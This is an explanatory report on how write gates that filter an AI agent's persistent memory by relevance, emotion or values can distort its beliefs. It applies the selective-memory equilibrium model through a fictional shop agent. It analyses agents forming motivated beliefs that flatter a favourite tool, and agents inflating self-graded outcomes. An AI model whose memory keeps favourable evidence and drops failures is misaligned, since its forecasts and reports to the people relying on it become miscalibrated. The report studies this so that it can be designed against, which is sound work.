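# Does filtering what an agent remembers by its values corrupt its world model?

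## How agents decide what to remember, and what filtering by values means

Persistent memory is the set of records that an AI agent keeps outside its language model's weights and can read in later sessions. An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps, such as running commands, reading the results and answering people, sometimes for months. The model alone retains nothing between sessions, because its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and its context window, the text it can process at one time, starts afresh. Anything the agent knows about an earlier session must therefore come from a file or database it wrote to during that session.

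An agent cannot use everything it has seen, so it needs a rule, called the write gate, to determine which observations enter persistent memory and which are dropped. Many gates test whether a record will be useful, and a few test whether it is likely to be true. Others contain a value criterion, which is any test that refers to what the agent wants, approves of or cares about. An agent builds its world model (its beliefs about what is the case and what follows from what, with their probabilities) partly from its own records. If a value criterion selects records by how well they suit the agent's values, the agent's beliefs may come to suit those values too, whatever the facts are.

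A made-up case will help distinguish the different filters. A coding agent maintains a small shop's website and has a favourite deployment tool, the program that copies new code to the live servers. "Favourite" here means only that the agent's instructions, profile or training lead it to pick this tool, and speak well of it, where another would do. The word implies nothing about an inner life. The agent recommended the tool to the owner in the first week and has used it ever since. One Thursday the tool times out halfway through, and the shop's page goes down for twenty minutes. The agent now has a candidate memory: "Deployment tool failed on Thursday, timed out, shop down 20 minutes."

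### Why the agent has to choose

There is a strong case for giving agents a memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debugging assistant without one. Every Monday it rereads the same documentation and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Even a small store of notes lets it avoid approaches that have already failed.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists three problems with a memory that never forgets: irrelevant records dilute the search results, storage grows, and old records crowd recent ones out of the context window. Storage is the least serious of these. A record's embedding, a list of numbers that lets a program search by meaning, takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million embeddings take about 3 gigabytes, which a phone can hold.

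Attention is the harder limit. Language models recall material from the beginning and end of a long context more reliably than material from the middle, and Du adds that each additional passage weakens the model's focus on the others. Lerma-Torres (2026), in *Human-Like Lifelong Memory*, cites a 2025 experiment in which a longer context alone cut performance by up to 85 percent, even when retrieval was perfect.

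Summarising also selects what an agent remembers. Du gives the example of an agent that has 50 interactions a day and repeatedly condenses its history. After a week, 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of compression. A rare detail from the first day, such as an instruction never to call the production database directly, tends to vanish by the third round without anyone deciding to drop it.

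### From an observation to a belief

Du writes the whole cycle as two equations:

a(t) = π( x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t) )

M(t+1) = U( M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t) )

The first equation gives the agent's action at step t. The policy π, in practice the language model, computes it from the current input x, what the retrieval function R returns from the memory M for that input, and the agent's goals g. The second equation gives the next state of the memory. The update function U, which includes the write gate, takes the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward-like signal r. Only the first equation includes the goals explicitly, but they can also affect the second through r, because a reward measures how well things went and an update rule can use it to decide which records to keep.

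When the deployment tool fails on Thursday, it returns an error, which the agent turns into a candidate record. The write gate passes or drops the record. If the record is stored, later maintenance can still merge it with other notes, replace it with a newer one or let it fade. Three weeks later, the owner asks for a new release, and a search of the store returns a few notes. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) splits this last stage into deciding which notes enter the context window and deciding how the prompt arranges and words them. The model uses what is in the window to estimate the chance that the tool will fail tonight, say 2 percent. Then it acts, perhaps by deploying at the busiest hour of the day.

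A record's retention probability is the chance that it passes the gate and is available later. Most systems don't state this probability explicitly, but *Learning What to Retain* (2026), a design for teams of cooperating models, comes close. Its "Memory Write Gate" scores each candidate for relevance to the task and novelty against the notes already in memory, converts the score into a probability, and stores the candidate with that probability. A third note about a timeout scores low on novelty because it resembles the first two, so the memory can show that a tool sometimes fails without showing how often.

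Errors at the gate matter more than errors in search. A later search may find a note that an earlier one missed, but a note dropped at the gate is gone, usually with no sign that it existed. Du also warns of a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes down, and what it has written shapes its next decisions.

### What existing gates test

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people operate through messaging apps, has an unusually well documented gate. During the day the agent appends observations to a file of daily notes. Each night a background pass, known as dreaming, stages the recent material, looks for recurring themes and promotes the strongest candidates to MEMORY.md, a small file that the agent normally loads at the start of a session. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* gives the signals that rank the candidates, with their weights as of November 2026:

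- relevance, the average quality of the match when searches retrieved the entry (0.30)
- frequency, the number of short-term signals that the entry has gathered (0.24)
- diversity of the queries that surfaced it (0.15)
- recency (0.15)
- recurrence over several days (0.10)
- conceptual richness, the density of concept tags (0.06)

A candidate must also meet separate minimums for total score, number of recalls and number of distinct queries. A language model then proposes additions, merges and replacements, and the program rejects any rewrite that would drop more than a quarter of the existing entries.

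All six signals measure a note's use, not whether it is true or whether the news is welcome. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* says that memory "graduates because it kept being useful, not because it was written confidently". The system addresses truth indirectly, by checking where a note came from. Code labels each entry by source, and the model cannot influence that code through what it writes. The pass then excludes material from untrusted sources such as web pages, however high it ranks. A stranger's bug report about the deployment tool could therefore never reach MEMORY.md through a web search, but the agent's own note about Thursday could if later searches kept returning it.

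Two details might still keep that note from being promoted. OpenClaw accepts no durable candidates from scheduled jobs, so a note about the same failure during an automatic nightly deployment would not be eligible. Promotion also depends on recall, so if an agent seldom searches for problems with its favourite tool, notes about those problems have few chances to score. This second effect is an inference from the rules, and the documentation doesn't report it. If it is real, an agent's preferences can affect which notes are promoted even though the rules don't include preferences as a criterion.

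A different design makes the decision at the moment of writing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, present A-MAC, which gives each candidate m five marks between 0 and 1 and adds them up with learned weights:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

The gate admits the candidate if S(m) reaches a threshold, and a threshold of 0.55 worked best. A language model scores utility (U) by whether the information is actionable, supports likely follow-up questions or captures a lasting preference. Confidence (C) measures how much of the candidate's wording also occurs, in the same order, in an earlier turn of the conversation. Novelty (N) is one minus the similarity to the nearest record in the store. Recency (R) is exp(−0.01τ), with τ in hours, so it falls from 1 to one half in about 69 hours and to 0.19 in a week. The type prior (T) is a fixed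 score for the kind of information, high for preferences and statements of identity and low for passing states.

Only the confidence score is meant to measure truth. It catches details that the model invented, but it can't catch a false statement by the user, because a verbatim copy of that statement gets the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the A-MAC gate on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, against labels for which candidates belong in memory. A-MAC admitted 97 percent of the candidates it should have, but only 41.7 percent of its admissions were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.583. Removing the type prior cut the score to 0.476, while removing confidence cut it only to 0.568. The benchmark measures agreement with the admission labels, not the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, so this small loss doesn't show that confidence is unimportant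 for accuracy.

The type prior gives "The owner prefers this deployment tool" a high score because it is a preference, while "The tool failed on Thursday" looks more like a passing state. Since the type prior is the most influential of the five factors, the shop's agent would tend to keep the preference and discard the evidence against it, even though the type prior doesn't depend on whether the news is good or bad.

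Designs that weight emotion start from the observation that people hold on to emotional events. In Bhardwaj's system, a record's strength is

S = α·log(1 + accesses) + β·importance + γ·confirmations + δ·emotional salience

with a floor below which it cannot fall. Retention after time t is exp(−t/S), and the system counts a record as forgotten at 0.05, which works out at t ≈ 3S. If the owner was furious about Thursday, the note lives longer. Source trust also plays a part: records from a source with no trust at all fade three times as fast. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar idea to emotional cues themselves, and turns them into lasting records according to their salience, their repetition, their importance in context and their relevance to decisions.

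Lerma-Torres goes further in a purely theoretical proposal that scores incoming information separately for thematic relevance, emotional charge, urgency, novelty, source trust and goal affinity. One high score is enough to protect an item, so a strong emotional charge protects it whatever its other scores, whereas in a weighted sum such as A-MAC's, a low confidence score can outweigh a high utility score. The threshold is lower for items that relate to the agent's identity, and items that aren't salient enough on any measure are lost.

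Emotion can also filter memories at retrieval. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) keeps factual and emotional notes in separate stores. From the emotional store, it takes the 30 notes closest in meaning to the situation, then keeps the ten with the greatest salience. Over three scenarios of family, workplace and friendship conflict, it retrieved on average 9.33 of the ten notes that the researchers had marked in advance as critical, compared with 5.00 without the salience step. Each scenario contained only 36 emotional notes, so the search by meaning removes just six and the salience step removes another 20. Five raters who didn't know which system had produced which reply gave the full system the highest average rating, but the pairwise differences were not statistically significant. The study measured retrieval and the quality of replies, but not whether the agent judged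 the other people in the scenario accurately.

Filtering can make an agent's beliefs far more accurate if it discards items because they are unreliable. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a gate that scores incoming items by their novelty and by the reputation and reliability of their source. On adversarial benchmarks, a model with this gate answered every question correctly, while a model that searched an ungated store answered 13.3 percent correctly.

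The table sorts the criteria by what they test.

| Design | Truth | Usefulness | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | origin of the note | all six ranking signals | none |
| A-MAC | confidence | utility, novelty, recency, type prior | none by name |
| Bhardwaj | source trust, confirmations | accesses, importance | emotional salience |
| Lerma-Torres | source trust | thematic relevance, urgency, novelty | emotional charge, goal affinity, closeness to identity |
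| *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* | source reputation and reliability | novelty | none |

The last two columns overlap, because whether a record is useful depends on the purpose. The gate in *ConMem* (2026), for example, simulates future conversations with and without the candidate record, compares the replies and decides by the net effect. This is close to a pure test of usefulness, but the result depends on what counts as a better reply. If cheerful replies score well, a note about Thursday's outage will look harmful because it makes the replies less cheerful.

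### Selection by subject and selection by outcome

Thursday's record shows that the deployment tool did not work on that run. Suppose it worked on Friday, in forty seconds and without an error. Friday's record would then cover the same question, whether the tool worked, with the opposite answer.

A gate selects by subject when it keeps or drops records because of what they are about, whatever the answer is. It selects by outcome when the answer itself makes a difference. With s for the question and y for the answer, selection by subject means that

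P(kept | s, y) = P(kept | s) for every y,

and selection by outcome means that P(kept | s, y) changes with y. A gate that keeps every note about deployments and none about the office calendar selects by subject, and leaves the agent knowing little about the calendar. A gate that keeps Friday's note with probability 0.9 and Thursday's with probability 0.3 selects by outcome. Anyone who read the surviving notes without knowing about the gate would think better of the tool than it deserves.

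Designers rarely make a gate depend directly on an outcome. More often, they use something that correlates with the outcome, so it helps to define "filtering by values" precisely.

### Four meanings of a value filter

*Relevance to goals* is the mildest filter. The shop's agent aims to keep the website running, so it keeps notes that bear on deployment. If the gate tests only for topic, Thursday's and Friday's notes both pass. The wording of the test matters a lot, though. A-MAC's utility rating gives higher scores to actionable information, and a failure is more actionable than an uneventful run, so a gate with that wording would be more likely to keep Thursday's note of the failure than Friday's note.

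*Size of the stakes* differs from relevance, since many relevant things are trivial. A gate can judge the stakes by subject, so that deployments to the live shop matter and those to a test server don't. It then keeps both notes again. If it judges the stakes by damage, it keeps only Thursday's. Emotional salience, when measured regardless of whether the emotion is positive or negative, works much like a measure of damage, because people get upset about twenty minutes of downtime but not about a smooth forty-second deployment. Such a gate can fill the store with failures even though it never tests whether news is good or bad.

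*Pleasantness of the news* depends on whether a feeling is positive or negative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, separates this from the feeling's strength using Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023 whose characters run on language models. The characters rate their memories for importance, which resembles arousal, and the retrieval rule treats praise and criticism alike if they are equally important, recent and relevant. The textbook then has an exercise in which students build a variant that adds the feeling's strength to the retrieval score, multiplying that strength by 1.5 if the feeling is negative. Suppose Thursday's note about the failure and a compliment from the owner both have a strength of 0.6 and tie on everything else. The note gains 0.9 and the compliment 0.6, so the agent retrieves the note first.

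That variant is biased towards bad news, modelled on people who remember insults longer than compliments. The textbook reports that this change alone measurably shifted the characters' behaviour, but gives no figures. A gate biased towards good news would keep Friday's note and drop Thursday's. Both gates select by outcome, but most people who worry about an agent that remembers what it likes have the second in mind.

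*Conformity to a moral or personal profile* measures how well a record matches a description of the agent's values or personality. In the simulated society of *AIvilization v0* (2026), each agent has a long-term profile with fields for belief, values, personality, mood, habits and a diary. The values and personality shape how the agent interprets and prioritises new experiences, and meaningful experiences revise the profile. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes a related criterion for robots that live with people: whether a memory helps the user to recognise this particular agent, even if it doesn't help with household tasks. In *Learning What to Remember* (2026), Chen and Cheng score memories on seven factors, one of which is the match with a value profile.

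How a profile filter treats Thursday's note depends on what counts as a match. Say the shop agent's profile contains the line "I champion this tool because it is open source." The note is on the same topic as that line but conflicts with what it says. A gate that scores similarity of wording will probably keep the note, so in effect it selects by topic. A gate that uses a language model to judge whether the record fits the agent's values may well drop it. Moral profiles have the same ambiguity. An agent whose profile includes loyalty as a value could keep everything that bears on its loyalty to the owner, or only the episodes that reflect well on the owner.

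### When a belief is motivated

A belief is motivated if changing only how much the agent wants it to be true would change the belief. To test for this, we can randomly give one copy of the shop's agent a profile that favours this tool and another copy a profile that favours a rival. We then run both through the same hundred deployments, with the same error messages, and ask each for the probability that this tool will fail tonight. If one answers 3 percent and the other 12 percent, the preference has influenced their beliefs, and those beliefs are motivated even if one happens to be right.

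Agents often favour a tool because it is reliable, so a preference can carry information about the world. Assigning preferences at random removes that link. An agent may also be more careful with a tool it likes, for example by checking the configuration twice, which makes failure less likely. The two copies would then give different answers, and both could be correct. To rule this out, the test has to specify who will run tonight's deployment and how.

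A preference can affect beliefs at different points in the cycle. If both copies have identical notes and still disagree, the cause is how they weigh those notes. This is desirability bias, which means expecting an outcome more because one wants it, given the same evidence. But the copies may also disagree because their gates kept different notes. Each may then reason faultlessly from the notes it has, so neither would find an error by checking its own reasoning. The belief is still motivated, because swapping the preferences changes it.

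Some quite innocent conditions produce the same rosy forecast. An agent with ordinary optimism might put a 98 percent chance of success on every deployment tool, the rival included. It may be too hopeful, but a change of favourite would leave its forecast where it was. (Some people use "optimism" for a habit of expecting whatever one happens to want. That habit does respond to the swap, and it is motivated.)

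A prior is the estimate an agent holds before it sees new evidence, and a strong one can look like stubbornness. An agent that has seen a tool succeed 98 times and fail twice puts the failure rate at 2 percent. One more failure raises that only to 3 in 101, or about 3 percent. The agent would change its estimate just as little if it disliked the tool. It still learns from the evidence, since fifty further failures in a row would raise its estimate to 35 percent.

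Plain ignorance doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. If a colleague ran Thursday's deployment from another machine and told nobody, the agent wouldn't know about the outage, whichever tool it favoured. But if the agent's gate discarded a note about the outage that a copy with the opposite preference would have kept, the preference caused the gap in knowledge.

### What "corrupt" means

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) offers one way to measure a bad memory. Its contamination rate is the share of stored facts that turn out false when someone checks them against their source:

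ρ = (number of false facts in the store) / (number of facts in the store)

Admission precision is 1 − ρ, and admission recall is the share of correct candidates that the gate lets in. These are sensible measures for a gate meant to keep out things a model has made up.

Contamination rate, precision and recall can all look good even when a value filter gives the agent a false belief. Suppose the deployment tool succeeds in 40 runs and fails in 10, the agent writes an accurate note about each, and the gate keeps all the successes and none of the failures. The contamination rate is zero, precision is perfect and recall is 80 percent. From these accurate records, a naive reader, an agent that treats the records it kept as all that happened, will conclude that the tool never fails, although it failed in one run out of five.

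This report therefore calls a world model corrupt if it contains false or miscalibrated beliefs. Beliefs are calibrated when the agent's stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. For example, if the agent gives a 20 percent chance of failure on each of many nights, about one in five of those nights should end in failure. A world model is merely incomplete where the agent has no belief on a matter, or holds one with as much doubt as its evidence warrants.

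If the gate had dropped all fifty notes, and the agent had told the owner that it had no record of the tool's reliability, the agent's world model would have been incomplete on that point but not corrupted. Incompleteness can cause problems too, and a gate that discards whole subjects may be a poor one. But an agent with no notes has a reason to try the tool on a test server before the next release, which an agent with forty favorable notes lacks.

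## How a selective memory produces false beliefs

A gate that drops every failure is an extreme case, and most gates that favour good news would let some bad news through. Even then, an agent may never learn roughly how often things go wrong, however much experience it gets. *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) proves this using a model of people who remember some experiences more readily than others and don't allow for this when they learn from their memories. The mathematics is the same whether the memories are in a head or a file.

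### From experiences to settled behaviour

In each period of the model, the agent meets a situation s, chooses an act a and gets an outcome y, which together make up one experience. For the shop's agent, s might be a large release on a busy evening, a might be using the favourite tool, and y might be a timeout. The true probability of the outcome, given the situation and the act, is p₀(y | s, a). The agent doesn't know p₀. It starts with a set Θ of theories that it considers possible, each with its own probabilities p(y | s, a), and a prior μ that gives every theory an initial weight. Θ includes the true theory, so any error that follows can't come from the agent having ruled out the truth at the start.

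Selective memory enters through a function m(s, a, y), the probability that the agent remembers an experience of that kind. For an AI agent, m is the retention probability, written as a function of what the record contains. Each experience survives or disappears independently of the others. (In the full model, m also depends on the agent's present situation, since a bad mood can bring back bad memories. A write gate acts before that situation arises, so the dependence drops out.)

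The agent then reads its memories naively. It gives each theory p the weight

μ(p) × p(y₁ | s₁, a₁) × p(y₂ | s₂, a₂) × …

with one factor for each experience it remembers, and scales the weights so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, and the agent makes no mistake in using it. Forgotten experiences simply contribute no factor. Finally, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff for the current period.

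Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who takes an IQ test again and again. The true chance of passing is 0.5. The person remembers every pass, but remembers a failure only with probability 0.8. Out of 100 tests, 50 passes and 40 failures stay in memory, so the person comes to believe that the pass rate is 50/90, or 5/9. (The assumption has some support: in an experiment by the economist Florian Zimmermann, people were less likely to recall poor IQ feedback a month later than good feedback.)

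Someone with a perfect memory and a fixed belief that their pass rate is 5/9 would behave the same way. But if each failure comes with praise for something else, which makes it less unpleasant, the forgetful person will remember more failures and come closer to the truth, while the dogmatic person will still believe the rate is 5/9.

To handle more complicated cases, the model needs a general way to find the theory that a distorted record favours. Let σ be the agent's strategy, which names an act σ(s) for every situation, and let ζ(s) be the frequency with which situation s arises. In the long run, the record favours the theories p in Θ that maximise

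Σ_s ζ(s) Σ_y m(s, σ(s), y) · p₀(y | s, σ(s)) · log p(y | s, σ(s))

The last factor, log p, is the score that a theory earns when outcome y occurs. It is close to zero if the theory made y almost certain and very negative if the theory made y almost impossible. The factor p₀ weights that score by how often y really happens, m weights it again by how often the agent remembers y, and ζ averages over situations. Without m, this would be the ordinary measure of fit, and the truth would win. With m, the winner is whichever theory best fits what the agent remembers. If the agent considers every distribution of outcomes possible, the winner is just the remembered frequencies:

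believed p(y) = m(y)·p₀(y) / Σ_z m(z)·p₀(z)

A selective-memory equilibrium is a strategy that, in every situation, picks a best act given some belief over the winning theories. The main theorem is that if the agent follows the same strategy forever from some date on, that strategy must be a selective-memory equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent settles on a strategy that isn't one. As its memories accumulate, they get closer to the m-weighted distribution by the law of large numbers, and its beliefs concentrate on the theories that fit that distribution best. Its strategy is not a best reply to those beliefs, so it will eventually do something else.

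The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle. A second theorem shows that it will if the same theory fits the remembered record best whatever the agent does, and that theory has a single best reply in every situation. The theorems also let the number of remembered experiences grow without limit, so the model doesn't fully match an AI agent with a small memory file. In a follow-up model by Fudenberg and colleagues, where memory is bounded, beliefs can keep shifting with the handful of experiences that happen to be in memory, and only the frequencies of different choices may stabilise.

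In the main model, the agent may forget an experience today and recall it tomorrow. With a write gate, the agent either stores an experience at once and keeps it, or loses it for good. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023) analyse this case in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, an earlier version with a longer appendix. After each experience, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule with probability m(s, a, y), and otherwise leaves them unchanged. If behaviour settles under this rule, it again settles on a selective-memory equilibrium.

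### A supplier that fails three times in ten

Suppose the shop's agent also orders stock, and one supplier delivers 70 of 100 orders on time. The gate keeps a note of a success with probability 0.9 and a note of a failure with probability 0.3. On average, the memory store will hold notes of 63 successes and 9 failures. A naive reader divides 9 by 72 and gets a failure rate of 12.5 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent.

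For each order, the agent can buy a backup elsewhere for 20. A failure without a backup costs 100, and skipping the backup costs 30 per order on average. The agent thinks this average is only 12.5, so it skips the backup and loses an average of 10 more per order than if it had bought one.

The true odds of success to failure are 7 to 3, and the gate multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, which gives 7 to 1. The backup is worth buying as long as the true odds are below 4 to 1, so any multiplier above 12/7, or about 1.7, makes the agent wrongly skip it. A gate that kept 90 percent of successes and half of the failures would have a multiplier of 1.8. Anyone who inspected its store would still find plenty of failures and might well conclude that the gate was fair.

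More experience makes the agent more confident but doesn't correct its error. After 10,000 orders the store holds about 6,300 successes and 900 failures, so the remembered failure rate is still 12.5 percent. An agent that starts out undecided between failure rates of 10 and 30 percent can become confident in the wrong one after only 100 orders. The complete record of those orders favours 30 percent, the true rate, by more than four million to one. The 72 surviving notes are all accurate, but they favour 10 percent by about 380 to one.

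An agent with an open mind and a selective memory can always find a theory that fits what it remembers. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, it therefore has less reason to discover its mistake than someone with a fixed wrong assumption, who may eventually notice that the data don't fit it.

The example assumes that the agent knows which orders failed, but often it has to guess. According to *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), true labels are usually unavailable when an agent writes to memory, so the agent or a closely related model grades the episode and decides whether to store it. Suppose the agent counts an order as delivered once the supplier sends a confirmation, and mistakes 10 of the 30 failures for successes. With the same gate, the store would hold 72 apparent successes and 6 failures, and the believed failure rate would drop to 7.7 percent.

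### How the error reaches other beliefs

Fudenberg and colleagues extend the IQ example to someone who also works on a project with a co-worker. The project succeeds with probability αp₀ + (1 − α)q₀, where p₀ is now the person's own ability, q₀ is the co-worker's, and α is the person's share of the work. As before, the person remembers every period in which they passed a test but only some of those in which they failed. The project's outcome doesn't affect what they remember, so their memories of the project are a fair sample, and they get its success rate right.

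The trouble is that they overrate themselves. To reconcile a high opinion of their own ability with a project that succeeds no more often than it does, they have to think less of the co-worker:

believed q = q₀ − α/(1 − α) × (believed p − p₀)

If a person and their co-worker both have an ability of 0.5, and the person remembers failed tests with probability 0.8, the person rates their own ability at 0.56. If the two split the work equally, the person rates the co-worker's ability at 0.44.

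The same thing can happen to the shop. A customer's parcel arrives on time only if the supplier and the courier both do their jobs, and the courier fails one time in ten, independently of the supplier. That makes 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent of parcels on time, and the shop's accounts, which pass through no gate, show this figure correctly. The agent thinks the supplier succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. It works out that the courier must succeed 63/87.5, or 72 percent of the time, and so blames the courier for a failure rate of 28 percent instead of 10. It may well sack the courier and keep the supplier. No gate ever filtered a note about the courier. (If the agent had a full set of courier notes, the figures would clash, and an agent that compared them would have a clue that something was wrong.)

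The agent's own choices can then deepen the error. If the person in the project can decide how much to delegate, they take on more of the work once they rate the co-worker at 0.44. But as the co-worker's share shrinks, their real ability has less effect on the result, so explaining the same disappointment requires a lower rating. When the person does 80 percent of the work, they rate the co-worker at 0.28. At 90 percent, the rating reaches zero, although the co-worker's ability has not changed. Fudenberg and colleagues find that this process has a single end point, with less delegation and a lower opinion of the co-worker than at the start.

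A different loop arises when an agent stops gathering evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that sees repeated timeouts from an API, a connection it uses to call another program, and stores the conclusion "API X failed". The timeouts may have come from a temporary limit on requests, but the note omits that possibility. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several explanations with their probabilities. The agent then has a reason to try the API again, and it corrects its beliefs when the call succeeds. The method had the best average performance on both benchmarks in the study.

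Permanent storage makes this second loop worse, even when the gate has no bias. Say the agent knows that the shop's old courier is on time on 60 percent of days. It expects a new courier to be better, and the new one is in fact on time on 70 percent of days. By bad luck, the new courier is late on each of its first three days, and the agent goes back to the old one. A person whose memories come and go will one day fail to recall any of those three days, fall back on their first impression and give the new courier another chance. An agent that keeps three notes in a file rereads them every morning and stays with the old courier. Fudenberg and colleagues make the general point that an agent with permanent memory can get stuck in behaviour that it would eventually abandon if its memory fluctuated.

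An agent that overrates a supplier keeps ordering from it and seeing failures, so the error persists only because the gate keeps those failures out of memory. If the agent underrates a supplier, it stops ordering and sees no new results, so the error persists even without further filtering.

### When selection does no harm

Only the relative sizes of the retention probabilities matter for long-run beliefs. Heavy forgetting slows learning but doesn't bias it if every kind of note is equally likely to be kept. If the gate kept every kind of note about the supplier with probability 0.3, the store would hold 21 successes and 9 failures, and the agent would correctly infer a failure rate of 30 percent. Those 30 notes would give a more accurate estimate than the 72 that the biased gate kept.

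Retention can also vary widely between situations without doing lasting damage. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if m depends on neither the act nor the outcome, an agent whose theories include the true one will end up right about the consequences of what it does. It may still be wrong about acts it never tries, as any agent may. The same argument applies to a gate that also depends on the act, because an agent with a settled strategy performs only one act in each situation. For a given situation and act, however, retention must not depend on the outcome.

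This holds under two conditions. The gate must keep some records from each situation, or the agent has nothing to learn from, and the agent must already know how often each situation arises. Without that knowledge, an agent that keeps every note about security alerts and none about quiet nights can be right about what an alert means but still conclude, from counting its notes, that no night is quiet.

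Statisticians make the same distinction when they classify missing data. Data are missing completely at random if every value is equally likely to be missing. They are missing at random if that likelihood depends only on things the analyst still knows, such as the type of order. They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing value itself, even among cases that otherwise look alike. A gate that selects by subject produces data that are missing at random, provided the agent analyses each subject separately, while a gate that selects by outcome produces data that are missing not at random.

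The formula for remembered frequencies is also an old one in statistics. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) traces the problem behind it to R. A. Fisher. If an observer records each value y with probability w(y), the recorded values follow a distribution proportional to f(y)·w(y), where f is the true distribution (f and w are p₀ and m in our notation). An analyst who knows w can correct the distortion by weighting the records, but if w is entirely unknown, the records can't determine f. For example, the 63 successes and 9 failures in the supplier's store fit equally well with a failure rate of 12.5 percent and a fair gate, a rate of 30 percent and a gate that keeps successes three times as readily as failures, or a rate of 50 percent and a gate that keeps them seven times as readily.

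Selection by subject can still mislead an agent that lumps subjects together. Suppose the supplier's 100 orders consist of 50 standard orders, of which 5 fail, and 50 custom orders, of which 25 fail. The gate keeps every note about a standard order and one in five about a custom order, whether or not the order failed. The store then holds 50 standard notes with 5 failures and 10 custom notes with 5 failures. An agent that calculates a failure rate for each type gets 10 percent and 50 percent, which are correct. But if it pools the notes to estimate the supplier's overall failure rate, it gets 10 out of 60, or about 17 percent, when the actual rate for the 100 orders is 30 percent.

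If the gate drops every custom order, the agent remembers only standard ones. This does no harm if the agent admits that it knows nothing about custom orders. But if it assumes that all orders are alike, it will expect one in ten custom orders to fail, when half of them do. The reassuring result doesn't apply to an agent that makes this assumption, because the result requires the truth to be among the theories the agent considers. The assumption is false for this supplier, and the agent can't discover that from the notes it kept.

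### Gates that exaggerate bad news

The formula also applies when the gate favours unpleasant outcomes. If the supplier's gate instead kept failures with probability 0.9 and successes with probability 0.3, as a gate that selects for damage or upset might, the store would hold 21 successes and 27 failures, and the agent would estimate the failure rate at 56 percent. If the backup cost 40 instead of 20, it wouldn't be worth buying at the true failure rate, but the agent would buy it anyway and again lose an average of 10 per order.

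A gate can also favour both the best and the worst outcomes. Fudenberg and colleagues work through a choice between a safe payment of 2.5 and a gamble that pays 0, 4 or 8 with equal probability. The agent is mildly averse to risk and values an amount of money at its square root. The gamble is worth 1.61 on average and the safe payment 1.58, so an agent with a full memory gambles. If the agent instead remembers every 0 and every 8 but only one 4 in ten, nearly half of the gambles in its memory paid 0, nearly half paid 8, and fewer than 5 percent paid 4. The gamble now seems to be worth only 1.44, so the agent takes the safe payment. The average payment in its memory is still exactly 4, the true average, so checking the average would not reveal the error.

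Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when a gamble's payoffs are symmetric around their average, a tendency to remember extreme payoffs can lead a risk-averse agent to avoid a good gamble, but can't make it settle on one it would reject with a full memory. When payoffs are very lopsided, the same tendency can make the agent gamble too much, because it may remember a rare, huge prize and forget many of the small losses.

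Gates that favor novelty make rare events seem more common than they are. Suppose an outage happens in one run out of 100, and the gate keeps every note of an outage but only a tenth of the notes on routine runs. The record will then hold 9.9 routine runs for every outage, and a naive reader will put the chance of an outage at about 9 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues connect this bias with prospect theory, an account of choice under risk in which people give small probabilities too much weight.

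Remembering mainly mistakes can even keep an agent from ever settling on one action. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, adapted here to the shop, the agent bets each day on whether demand will be high or low. Demand is high on 30 percent of days, so the agent does best by always betting on low. The gate keeps every wrong bet and one correct bet in a hundred. If the agent always bets on low, its notes are nearly all about days when demand was high, and it comes to believe the chance of high demand is about 98 percent. If it always bets on high, its notes suggest a chance of less than half a percent. Either way, its notes make the other bet look better, so it keeps switching.

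Experiments with language models have found a pessimistic distortion too. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools for a routine task. A log of at least 180 runs of each tool showed success rates of 80 to 93 percent for the better one and 50 to 70 percent for the worse. In the latest run, the better tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, as many agents now do. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool. The models picked the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced it.

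When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson from that success had almost no such effect on the next choice. After the unlucky failure, six of the 11 models showed a clear effect and the other five showed little or none. The worlds were synthetic and each model read only one lesson, so the figures don't show how often working agents make this mistake.

No record was missing in Nakayashiki's experiment, but the lesson gave one failure more influence than a single log entry deserved. In theory, this has much the same effect as a filter. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if an agent has its full record but gives some experiences less weight than others, any behaviour it settles on is also a selective-memory equilibrium, with the weights in the role of m. A value criterion applied when the agent reads its notes can therefore do the same kind of damage as one in the write gate.

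### What changes if the reader knows that it forgets

The argument depends on the agent reading its notes naively, which an AI agent needn't do. Its designer could tell it that a gate exists, or number the orders so that gaps in its notes are visible. But knowing about the gaps won't change the agent's estimate if it assumes that the missing orders went like the rest. Suppose the shop's agent knows that it placed 100 orders and has notes on 72, of which 9 failed and 63 succeeded. Under that assumption, it will add 3.5 failures and 24.5 successes for the 28 missing orders, and its estimated failure rate will still be 12.5 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that knows it forgets but thinks it forgets everything equally has the same equilibria as one that doesn't know it forgets.

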